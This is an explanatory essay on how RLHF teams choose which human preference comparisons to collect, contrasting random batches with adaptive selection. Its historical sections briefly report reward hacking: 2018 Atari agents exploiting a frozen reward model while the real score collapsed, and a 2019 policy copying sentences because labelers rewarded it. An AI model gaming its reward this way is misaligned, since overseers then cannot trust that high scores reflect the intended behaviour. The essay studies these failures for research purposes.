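# Why Industrial RLHF Collects Human Comparisons in Random Batches

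## Random batches and adaptive selection

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Many thousands of these judgments are used to train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. Further training then makes the language model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats it as one of three kinds of training that now follow a model's initial training on internet text, along with imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

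Human judgments take time and money to collect, so companies must choose which ones to collect. Since at least the 1960s, statisticians have studied how to choose the most informative measurements. Companies that train language models instead mostly pick material for comparison at random and send it to annotators in large batches.

### From one comparison to a trained model

A comparison is a single human judgment of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many language models. The question was who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source. The person comparing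 the two answers preferred GPT-4's.

In industry, the people making comparisons are usually paid labelers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used them to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most of the prompts came from customers who typed them into a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, and labelers wrote the rest. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some of these prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For about 33,000 prompts, labelers then ranked several model-written responses by quality, and each pair in a ranking counts as a comparison. OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number.

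The last stage needed no labelers. The policy (the language model in training) wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A team can then repeat the cycle, called a round, with new comparisons of the improved policy's responses. But most of InstructGPT's comparisons were of responses from models that had only been through the imitation stage.

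A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the labelers' choices to the reward model's numbers. If response A has score rA and response B has score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap counts, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. Training looks for scores that make the labelers' actual choices probable, by minimizing the following loss over all comparisons:

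loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))) )

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3. On the South African question, training raises the score of GPT-4's answer relative to "Jacob Zuma" until the gap is wide. After that, the pair has almost no effect on training.

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed DPO, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO replaces each response's score with a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, then minimizes the same loss. It still needs comparisons, so a team that uses it must still decide which pairs to label.

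### What makes a batch random

To build a random batch, a team draws comparisons without using the current model to find the most informative ones. Labelers judge the whole batch before the team retrains. The team may still choose the pool of prompts carefully. For InstructGPT, OpenAI removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, took no more than 200 from any one user, and removed personal information. Labelers could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. These filters shape the data a good deal, but none depends on which responses the reward model has trouble ranking.

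In adaptive selection, also called active learning, the team runs the current model over a pool of candidate pairs and sends labelers the ones it expects to learn most from. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) write in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that in most practical RLHF, teams instead pick prompts uniformly at random from a pool, have the model write a pair of responses to each, and send all the pairs to labelers.

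It is easy to run together two decisions here. One concerns timing, meaning how many labels come in before the model changes. The other concerns what determines which pairs get a label. Any answer to one is compatible with any answer to the other:

- **Random, in batches.** This is the usual industrial practice as Das and colleagues describe it.
- **Random, one at a time.** Chat products sometimes show a user two responses and ask which is better. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, reproduces an example from ChatGPT. Such labels trickle in singly, and the product can pick the conversations without reference to any model's uncertainty.
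- **Adaptive, one at a time.** In the theoretical version of their algorithm, Das and colleagues fit a reward model, find the prompt and the two responses with the greatest uncertainty, get one label, and refit.
- **Adaptive, in batches.** Das and colleagues also give a batch version for practical use. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, work in batches from the start: in each round they generate a pool of pairs, select as many as the budget allows, collect the labels, add them to the old data and retrain.

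Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, treat one-at-a-time collection as a special case of batched collection, and call batches more realistic for labeling at scale. Batching limits adaptive selection, because the last pair in a batch of 5,000 must be chosen without the labels on the other 4,999. A selection rule can partly make up for this by scoring the batch as a whole, so that a near-copy of a pair already in the batch adds little to the score.

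Slow labelers or a fixed delivery schedule can explain why a company collects comparisons in batches, but not why the batches are random. There must be another reason for that, such as selection rules not working well enough or saving too little to be worth the trouble.

### How much a well-chosen comparison can save

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label's Fisher information about the gap between two responses' scores is p(1−p), where p is the probability that a labeler prefers the first response. The more Fisher information a set of labels carries, the more precise the estimate of the gap can be.

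| Gap between scores | p | Information per label, p(1−p) | Labels needed to fix the gap to within a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 127 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 238 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 553 |

The last column uses the standard large-sample approximation. The ratio between the rows carries over to realistic datasets, where many different pairs jointly determine the reward model, even though nobody would collect 553 labels on one pair. A label at a gap of 0 gives about as much information as five and a half labels at a gap of 3. Shen and colleagues compare a pair with a large gap to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. The South African question is probably close to that. If 95 labelers in 100 would choose GPT-4's answer, the gap is about 3, and paying for another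 label on the pair would mostly waste money.

A figure from Ouyang and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how often random sampling wastes labels in this way. Their labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two labelers who choose independently, each with probability p of preferring the first response, disagree with probability 2p(1−p), so a disagreement rate of 27.4% implies an average p(1−p) of about 0.137. The maximum is 0.25, so replacing every pair with a perfect tie would yield at most 1.8 times as much information per label, far less than the factor of five and a half in the table. This estimate assumes that the labelers are interchangeable and that all of their disagreement comes from independent random choice, and neither assumption is quite true. If adaptive selection can save much more than this, the rest has to come from not paying for labels on questions that earlier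 labels have already settled.

### Why near-ties are not enough

If two responses differ only by a comma, comparing them reveals almost nothing that applies to other responses, even though the gap is 0 and p(1−p) is at its maximum. In the full expression that Liu and colleagues give for a simple reward model, a comparison's information is p(1−p) multiplied by a term that grows with the difference between the two responses' features, the internal numbers the model uses to represent a text. When the features are nearly identical, the product is close to zero. Shen and colleagues therefore look for pairs with very different features but only moderately different rewards.

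How much a new comparison teaches the reward model also depends on what has already been labeled. Suppose a team has a thousand comparisons of news summaries and none of medical advice. One more near-tie between summaries will hardly change the reward model, while the first few medical comparisons could change it a lot. Das and colleagues' rule accounts for this by picking the pair whose feature difference points in the direction that past comparisons have covered least.

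They also construct a case in which random sampling provably fails. Labels on all prompts but one give the reward model the same information, and the remaining prompt requires different information. With 10,000 prompts and a budget of 100 labels, there is at least a 98% chance that the sample misses the odd prompt, that the labels all point the same way, and that the reward model then ranks the odd prompt's two responses in the wrong order. The proof is sound, but it measures failure by the worst prompt, and a policy that goes wrong on one prompt in 10,000 would still score very well on average. Zhao and Jun also object to this measure, partly because it ignores how hard the particular problem is. The result is therefore evidence that random sampling can miss rare cases, but much weaker evidence that it wastes labels on ordinary ones. A team that knew about the rare case could also add more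 prompts like it to the pool by hand.

Researchers also disagree about what the labels should achieve. Suppose the evidence so far puts one pair's score gap between 1 and 5, and another's between −0.3 and 0.5. A rule that targets the largest uncertainty will pick the first pair, because its range is wider. Zhao and Jun would pick the second, because its better response is still unknown, while the order of the first pair is already clear. Their choice is right if the reward model only has to rank responses. But reinforcement learning also uses the size of the scores, so correct ranking may not be enough.

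Any selection rule has to use the current model's estimate of p, since nobody knows the true value. A poor model will select poorly, and a model the team has not retrained recently will keep selecting pairs whose answers have since become clear.

### Two reasons for a prediction of 50%

A reward model can put a pair at 50% because of epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information can remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A dictionary would show that it means head. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the outcome itself, so collecting more data doesn't remove it. In RLHF, it comes mainly from differences in what people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the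 example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose.

A reward model may predict 50% for a pair because its training data contained nothing similar, in which case a few labels may improve it a great deal. It may also predict 50% because labelers split evenly over long answers. The first few dozen labels then establish the split, and the next thousand mostly confirm it. A company that selects pairs simply because their predictions are near 50% will spend money on both kinds.

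Separating the two takes extra work. Teams usually estimate epistemic uncertainty by measuring disagreement within an ensemble, a set of reward models trained slightly differently. To measure disagreement among people, a team needs several labels on the same item, as in the method of *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), and those extra labels reduce the saving that adaptive selection is meant to provide. How reliable these uncertainty estimates are is also an open question. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several of them, reports that most studies had adopted a single method without evaluating it systematically.

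### What companies have disclosed

Most papers describe how a team collected its comparisons without explaining why, though a few give reasons. Ouyang and colleagues explain only some of their choices. They had labelers rank between four and nine responses at a time "in order to speed up comparison collection", but they give no reason for limiting each user to 200 prompts, so a reader has to guess that the aim was variety.

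Even the claim that random sampling is the norm rests on few sources. Das and colleagues call it the practice of most RLHF, but they cite only two papers, InstructGPT and an earlier one on summarization, both from OpenAI. Lambert describes preference data collection as one of the most opaque parts of the process, and reports that as of 2026 no open model has come with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Companies with closed models have disclosed even less. Some of them may be selecting comparisons by uncertainty without having said so, and we can't tell how many from the published papers.

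## 2017: Adaptive queries when answers took seconds

Industrial RLHF descends from a system that chose its comparisons by uncertainty. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught simulated robots to run and software agents to play Atari games by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behavior. The work, from OpenAI and DeepMind, involved no language models. The policy was a neural network that moved a robot's joints or pressed a game's buttons. It had no access to the game's score, so it learned the goal only from the comparisons.

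### Three processes running at once

The system had three parts, which ran side by side without waiting for one another:

1. The policy acted in the game or simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicted.
2. A selection step took pairs of clips from that behavior and sent them to a labeler, who answered "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell".
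3. The reward model trained on the answers, and its updated version went straight back to the first process.

The team added up the reward model's scores for each moment of a clip and put the two clips' totals into the Bradley-Terry formula. They also assumed that labelers answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

Labels came fastest at the start of training. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of all comparisons showed an untrained policy, and the labeling rate fell as training went on. In the Atari runs, the reward model was trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that comparisons of recent play carried enough weight.

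Contractors had to be at their screens while the policy trained, and they signed up for slots in a spreadsheet. Their instructions were to wait a minute and refresh the page if the server ran out of clips.

### Choosing pairs by variance

Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of three reward models to choose which pairs of clips to show labelers. They trained each model on a different random resample of the labels. For every pair they planned to show, they drew ten candidate pairs and had each model predict which clip in each pair the labeler would prefer. They then showed labelers the pairs with the highest variance among the predictions.

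Suppose there are two candidate pairs of clips and the labeler will compare only one. The made-up numbers below are each model's probability that the labeler will prefer the first clip in the pair.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Pair B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.11 |

The rule picks pair B. All three models predict a near tie on pair A, and one more label probably wouldn't change that. On pair B, models 1 and 3 can't both be right, and a label is evidence about which one is wrong. A team that had only one of the three models and chose the pair with the prediction nearest 50% would pick pair A, whichever model it had. So the ensemble offers some protection against using labels on aleatoric uncertainty.

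That protection depends on computing the variance from the models' probabilities. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) use the models' votes instead in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. If a share p of the models favors the first clip, the variance is p(1−p), so with three models the score is always either 0 or 0.22. Two of the three models favor the first clip in both pair A and pair B, so both pairs score 0.22 and rank equally. The description in the 2017 paper fits either version.

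Christiano and colleagues called the rule "a crude approximation". They would have preferred to rank queries by expected value of information, meaning how much each answer is expected to improve the outcome. High variance can be a poor guide to that value. For example, if the models disagree about a robot lying in a position it will never be in again, a label would settle the disagreement without improving the policy.

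### What made the loop practical

The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to answer the average query. Each experiment with real people took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. One demonstration, a one-legged robot doing backflips, took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

The networks were also tiny. The robotics reward model had two layers of 64 units, and the Atari one had well under a million weights, so the system could keep retraining them while people answered. Scoring the candidate pairs took little extra compute. The reward model already had to score all 50 million timesteps of an Atari run to train the policy. Scoring ten candidate pairs for each of 5,500 labels, with two 25-timestep clips per pair, added 2.75 million timesteps, or about 5%. Training three reward models instead of one probably added more compute.

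Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of both compute and labeling. An Atari run cost about $25, for about a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor. Its roughly 5,000 labels took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Because compute cost about as much as labeling, they concluded that further savings on labels were already bringing diminishing returns. On their figures, a selection rule that halved the number of labels would save $18 out of $61. It would not necessarily shorten the run, since labeling took only five hours of the day.

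Contractors answered at uneven rates, and the team blamed one contractor's unusual schedule for irregular progress on one of the robotics tasks. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as or slightly worse than the same number of labels computed from the true score, and often only as well as 40% fewer computed labels. The team suggested that the shortfall might come from mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, or the uneven pace of labeling, which could concentrate labels in a narrow stretch of play.

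### Random queries in the same experiments

To test the selection rule, the team reran training with pairs drawn uniformly at random, using computed labels in place of human ones. Each robotics run used 700 labels and each Atari run 5,500. They plotted learning curves averaged over five runs per robotics task and three per Atari game, and wrote that in some tasks the rule "actually impairs performance". They didn't name those tasks or give the size of the loss in the text. With so few runs behind each curve, modest gaps in either direction could be chance.

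Another variant in the same experiments, which collected every comparison at the start of training, clearly did harm. The reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, some of the resulting policies avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so they repeated the same volley endlessly. Labels on the policy's recent behavior therefore mattered a great deal, but a team can get them by drawing recent clips at random. The result supports frequent collection but not adaptive selection.

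A year later, a team from the same two companies dropped the rule. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games and chose clips uniformly at random. They wrote that they would ideally have selected by uncertainty, but that the 2017 ensemble "did not improve on uniform sampling and slowed down the reward model updates". They gave no measurements to support this, but three of them had helped develop the original method.

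The human labelers for Ibarz and colleagues already worked in batches, about once every six hours. On the full schedule, they provided 6,300 labels after the initial 500, spread over 500 training iterations. Six hours covered about 12 iterations, so each session required roughly 150 labels, or 12 minutes of work at the assumed rate of 750 labels an hour. Training still needed new labels throughout. When the team froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it, agents in three games found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the real score collapsed.

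### Later tests in simulated control

Researchers in robotics and games have kept testing selection rules, with better results than the 2018 verdict would suggest. Shin and colleagues learned rewards and trained policies entirely from recorded behavior. They first discarded tasks on which a constant reward produced nearly as good a policy as the true reward, since those tasks can't be used to judge a reward model, and were left with five. In the table, a score of 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward, and 0 matches a random policy.

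| Task | Random queries | Ensemble disagreement | Dropout disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 52.6 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 96.1 | 113.7 | 84.4 |
| Flow Merge (highway traffic) | 110.1 | 89.0 | 86.2 |
| Kitchen (robot arm) | 79.6 | 105.0 | 48.5 |
| Average | 87.1 | 97.5 | 71.9 |

Ensemble disagreement beat random queries on four tasks and did worse on the traffic task, although the paper's closing discussion reports that it beat them on all five. Each result averages only three runs. The budgets were also very small: 10 comparisons in the small maze, 15 in the medium one and 200 for HalfCheetah. With 10 labels, one wasted query is a tenth of the data, so these conditions favor careful selection.

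The last column uses the same disagreement rule with an uncertainty estimate that takes less compute. Dropout switches off random units in a single network, and the estimate is how much the prediction varies over several repeats. Selecting pairs by this estimate did worse than selecting them at random on four of the five tasks. A bad uncertainty estimate can therefore be worse than none, because it uses up comparisons on the wrong pairs.

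Other robotics results are mixed. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, compared disagreement with random queries on a set of robot-arm tasks. Disagreement helped on some, most of all on opening a drawer, and made no difference on others. Training the reward model on ten earlier tasks first saved far more, cutting the labels needed for a new task by a factor of about 20. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses ensemble disagreement throughout, on the grounds that it "reliably resulted in highest performing policies" among the sampling methods in an earlier benchmark.

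In July 2026, Adikari, Peng and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *LEMUR*, using a running robot and two simulated teachers, one who wanted speed and one who wanted to save energy. Their adaptive sampler drew ten candidates for each query, as in 2017, but ranked them by entropy, which is highest when a prediction is near 50%. Over five runs, it stayed consistently ahead of uniform sampling by a small margin. They kept uniform sampling as their default, since it recovered most of the achievable return without the candidate pool or the uncertainty estimates. Clip length mattered more. With 300 queries per teacher, 50-step clips ended up well ahead of single steps. The test provides little evidence about ensembles, because entropy mixes the two kinds of uncertainty.

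### From video clips to text

Unlike the quality of a chatbot's answers, performance on a control task has a true score, so researchers can check whether better queries led to a better policy. But the same score usually supplies the labels, which makes them unrealistically good. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built their benchmark, *B-Pref*, to address this problem, with simulated teachers who make mistakes, skip questions or attend mainly to the end of a clip. They tested two learning methods, both of which selected queries by disagreement. The methods did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did poorly when teachers flipped 10% of them or chose with some randomness.

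Lee and colleagues did not rerun those two methods with random queries, so selection may not have caused the damage. But consistent labels should especially help a selection rule, because the models can then learn nearly everything they disagree about. If adaptive selection brings only mixed gains with clean labels, it's reasonable to expect less from it on text, where InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with one another on more than a quarter of comparisons.

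On the other hand, random sampling is more likely to miss rare cases with a chatbot, whose prompts range from tax law to poetry. A robot learning to run has only one task, and a modest random sample of its clips covers most of what it does. Experiments on control tasks can't settle which effect is larger, and the 2022 test of an ensemble on text summaries is much more direct evidence.

Delay is even harder to study with a simulated teacher, because it labels each pair immediately and the reward model used to select the pair is still current when the label arrives. Even the human contractors in 2017 needed only a few seconds per pair. Reading two long answers takes longer, and the first live labeling system for text, in 2019, had to keep people supplied with pairs while they read.

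## 2019: A live labeling loop gives way to batches

OpenAI built the first live labeling system for text, but the team behind it soon recommended collecting labels in batches instead. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. Two tasks were to continue a passage from a book, one in a happy tone and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. The paper is one of the few in which a laboratory gives its reasons for collecting labels in batches.

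Freelancers working through Scale AI, a company that sells labeled data, made the judgments. Each saw a prompt with four responses, which spread the cost of reading the prompt, and picked the best one. The reward model predicts that choice with an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(labeler picks response b) = exp(r_b) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3) + exp(r_4))

Four equal scores give each response a 25% chance. A response that leads the other three by 1 has a 48% chance.

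### How the live system worked

As in 2017, labelers judged new responses from the current policy throughout training. The system periodically retrained the reward model on their judgments to keep it accurate as the policy changed.

A run lasted 2 million episodes. In each, the policy wrote one response and the reward model scored it. A schedule set how many labels the system needed before it could begin episode n:

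l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n / 2,000,000)²)

N₀ is the number of labels collected before training starts, and N is the total for the run. Halfway through training, n / 2,000,000 is 0.5 and 1 − 0.5² is 0.75, so three quarters of the other N − N₀ labels are due by then.

| Share of episodes completed | Share of remaining labels due |
|---|---|
| 10% | 19% |
| 25% | 44% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 94% |
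| 100% | 100% |

Labels are due at twice the average rate at the start of the run, and the rate then declines steadily to zero. Ziegler and colleagues don't explain this schedule. A plausible reason is that a label can affect only the episodes after it arrives, so earlier labels can influence more of the run.

If labelers fell behind the schedule, training paused until they caught up. To keep at least 1,000 queries waiting at all times, the system sent Scale another batch whenever the total requested so far was below l(n) + 1,000. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a blog post about the same work, an answer typically came back about 30 minutes after the policy wrote the responses. A queue of 1,000 and a wait of half an hour imply roughly 2,000 answers an hour. If each answer took a minute, more than 30 people had to be working at any moment.

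The team trained the reward model once before the first episode and 19 more times during the run, at equal steps in the label count. For the summarization runs with 60,000 labels, each retraining added at most about 3,000 new labels. The exact number depends on N₀, the number of labels collected in advance, which the paper doesn't state. If N₀ were 10,000, it would be 2,500. Each time, the team discarded the old reward model and trained a new one from GPT-2, making a single pass through all the labels so far.

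The retrainings were more frequent early on because labels came in faster then. If the 20 trainings divide the schedule evenly, the first retraining falls after about 51,000 episodes and the last after about 1.55 million, so the policy trains against a fixed reward model for the final 22% of the run. The system was live in the sense that labeling and training ran together and each could hold up the other, but even this system didn't learn from each label as it arrived.

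### How bad labels got through

Scale checked its freelancers with hidden test questions. It first taught the task to a few trusted labelers, had them judge a large set of GPT-2's responses, and kept the items on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these items into the freelancers' ordinary work and continually estimated each person's reliability. Scale removed freelancers from the task if they did badly on the test items.

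A check like this takes time, because one wrong answer proves little. In a live run, a careless freelancer's answers could get through as follows:

1. The freelancer answers a mixture of benchmark items and real queries.
2. Scale returns the real answers to OpenAI within about half an hour.
3. At the next retraining, the reward model learns from them, and the policy begins to train on the resulting scores.
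4. Wrong answers on benchmark items accumulate until Scale is confident enough to remove the freelancer.

With a large batch and a relaxed deadline, Scale can finish the last step before delivering anything, and throw the bad answers away.

A rough calculation shows how much the wait depends on the task. Suppose Scale wants to catch 90% of people who click at random while wrongly removing only 5% of honest workers. If honest workers give the expected answer 90% of the time, about four benchmark items are enough. At 60% it takes about 17, and at 40% about 80. If one query in ten is a benchmark item, a worker gives about 150 real answers while completing 17 benchmark items, and about 720 while completing 80. Choosing items on which trusted labelers agreed should have made honest workers more likely to give the expected answer, but Ziegler and colleagues don't report how often they did.

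The hidden benchmark items also became easier to recognize as training went on. They all came from the original GPT-2, while more and more of the real queries came from a policy that wrote differently. A freelancer who noticed could label the benchmark items carefully and rush through the rest.

Since each reward model started afresh, the team could in principle delete bad labels before the next retraining, if someone noticed them in time. But Ziegler and colleagues write that they often found drops in quality only after a run had finished, or well after. By then the policy had spent 2 million episodes learning from a series of reward models all trained on the suspect labels.

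### Software and debugging

Ziegler and colleagues also said the live design slowed their work. Collecting labels, training the reward model and training the policy all had to run as one distributed system, which took longer to build than three separate programs, and a bug in any part could ruin the whole run. When the learning itself went wrong, they often had to switch to fixed data, debug the reward model alone, and then switch back.

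One code change introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty that normally kept the policy close to ordinary language. The policy therefore learned to write fluent text that labelers would rate as low as possible. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop a run, like the cord that workers pull to halt a Toyota production line. Collecting labels in batches would have given somebody a natural occasion to look at the policy's output before paying for the next batch, though it wouldn't have prevented the bug.

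### How often labelers agreed

Throughout data collection, 5% of the queries went to five different labelers each. Two of the researchers later labeled 100 of these queries from the sentiment task and 100 from the Reddit task. The table gives the chance that two people picked the same response out of four.

| Who chose | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
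| Two labelers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two researchers | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

(The main text of the paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers. The table follows the more detailed appendix.)

Even the researchers, who had designed the tasks, disagreed with each other on nearly four queries in ten. Some of the disagreement is therefore aleatoric, and no vendor could have removed it. But the labelers' agreement rate was well below the researchers', so better labeling could have reduced the disagreement.

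On sentiment, labelers agreed with the researchers slightly more often than with one another. On Reddit summaries, they agreed with one another more often. The samples are small, but the pattern is consistent with labelers sharing a standard for summaries that the researchers didn't hold, and other evidence suggests they did. OpenAI instructed labelers to penalize inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying. Summaries copied from the article are usually accurate, and labelers can spot a copied sentence much faster than they can check a paraphrase. OpenAI concluded that labelers were using copying as a shortcut for judging accuracy.

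Labelers rewarded copying, and the policy learned to do it. After training on 60,000 labels, it copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But the researchers thought the human summaries were accurate and conveyed the overall message better.

Ziegler and colleagues attributed their failure to catch this partly to the live setting, which made quality control harder. Other factors probably contributed. Checking labelers against one another can't expose a shortcut that most of them take. The benchmark items were also poorly suited to exposing it, since the original GPT-2 seldom copied whole sentences. More time would have helped only if the researchers had used it to read the labels and compare them with their own judgments.

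### What live collection gained

To test whether live labels were worth the extra work, the team also trained policies on the same number of labels collected entirely from the original GPT-2's responses, which they called offline collection. Labelers then compared the two policies' output on 1,024 prompts per task, with three people voting on each.

| Task | Labels per policy | Preferred live | Preferred offline |
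|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Vivid description | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Live collection made no clear difference on the style tasks. Those tasks needed few labels, and policies trained on 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 labels performed about equally well. Ziegler and colleagues suggest this may be why offline labels were enough. GPT-2 had probably learned to tell happy text from sad during its original training, so the reward model had little left to learn.

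Labelers preferred the live policy's summaries by almost two to one, and the paper's introduction gives a larger margin for Reddit, 71%. Ziegler and colleagues found that the offline policy's Reddit summaries were often inaccurate. On ROUGE, an automatic score that measures word overlap with a human-written summary, the live policy led by 3 points on news and by about 0.1 on Reddit. The team warned that the 3-point lead could be largely noise, because training runs vary a lot and repeating them with human labelers is expensive.

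The human votes support that warning. On Reddit, a live policy trained on 60,000 labels won only 40% of the time against one trained on 30,000. Doubling the data shouldn't make a policy worse, so luck in training was probably enough to shift a result by about 10 points. The live policy beat the offline one by only somewhat more than that, 14 or 15 points above an even split, though it did so on both datasets. Some of that lead may also have come from the live policy better learning the labelers' preference for copied sentences, since the same workforce supplied the training labels and the final votes.

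The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain a team would lose by using batches. Offline labelers never saw the trained policy's responses, whereas a team that works in batches can draw each new batch from the latest policy. The experiment doesn't test whether slower labeling produces better labels either, because the team had expected live collection to be crucial and asked Scale for the same fast turnaround even in the offline experiments.

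### The move to batches

Ziegler and colleagues proposed batched collection as "the right middle ground" between live and offline collection. A team collects a batch of labels on the original model's responses, trains a reward model, and then trains the policy while the reward model stays fixed. Labelers then judge a batch of responses from the new policy, and the cycle repeats. Labels can take much longer to come back than in live collection, which gives the vendor time to check its workers. The team can also work on one component at a time. Ziegler and colleagues argued that retraining the reward model on all the data each round would still be easy, because human labels are too expensive for anyone to have very many.

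They had no results of their own for this design but cited an earlier project at Facebook. In *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) trained a small question-answering system on feedback about whether its answers were right. In simulation, the number of answers the system gave between updates made little difference. With real people, they preferred large batches because updating after every answer would have meant synchronizing many copies of the model, each talking to a different person.

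Batches sometimes caused problems, even in that simple setting. Li and colleagues also tried a method that learned by predicting the teacher's written feedback. When they trained it to convergence on one large batch at a time, its accuracy reached 100% in the third round, fell to 30% in the fourth, and repeated that rise and fall over the next two. Once the system was nearly always right, the next batch contained almost no negative feedback, and the method began giving the same answers to everything. Balancing the kinds of feedback in each batch fixed the problem. These questions had known correct answers, so the result is weak evidence about summaries, where the policy can drift into kinds of text that nobody has judged.

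OpenAI adopted batches in its next summarization project. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) sent labelers large batches of paired summaries and retrained on everything collected so far. They trained reward models on four successively larger sets of about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 comparisons. The total was close to that of the 2019 summarization runs, but the largest increase from one set to the next was ten times the number of new labels the live system had waited for before retraining.

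Agreement with the researchers improved a great deal. In 2020, labelers and researchers chose the same summary 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. These choices were between two summaries, so chance alone gives 50%. To compare the two years, it helps to ask how far each figure lies along the way from chance to perfect agreement:

| Reddit summaries | 2019, live | 2020, batches |
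|---|---|---|
| Researcher and labeler | 17% | 54% |
| Two researchers | 48% | 46% |

The researchers agreed with one another about as much as before, so the task probably hadn't become much easier. But the labelers now agreed with the researchers more often. The comparison is rough because the summaries came from different models and the 2020 figures leave out ties.

The improvement can't be attributed to batching alone, because the team changed how it managed labelers at the same time. New labelers went through paid training that showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They could ask questions in a shared chat room and at office hours, and some discussed their disagreements with the researchers on video calls. The team kept labelers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and fired the worst performers. Some of this would be possible in a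 live system, but it is much easier when labels aren't needed within half an hour.

In the same project, Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out labels from workers who agreed with the researchers less often didn't improve the reward model. Leaving out labels that workers had marked as uncertain made it worse. These results weaken the case for strict quality control, and the bad labels that slipped through in 2019 may have done less damage than the team feared. But the 2020 labelers had already passed a selection process, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of people who click at random.

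Batches later became standard in much larger commercial projects. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, describes 14 batches collected weekly, totaling more than a million comparisons.

Live updating has returned in research, but with simulated labelers. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind updated a reward model and a policy after every 64 comparisons. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the choices, which avoided the half-hour wait and the need to detect careless freelancers. In a batched version, they collected 25,600 comparisons before training each new policy. They write that shorter intervals give better results, but that repeated training soon becomes a burden. If the same holds with human labelers, a team that works in batches gives up some quality for a simpler system and better-checked labels.

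### Selection within a batch

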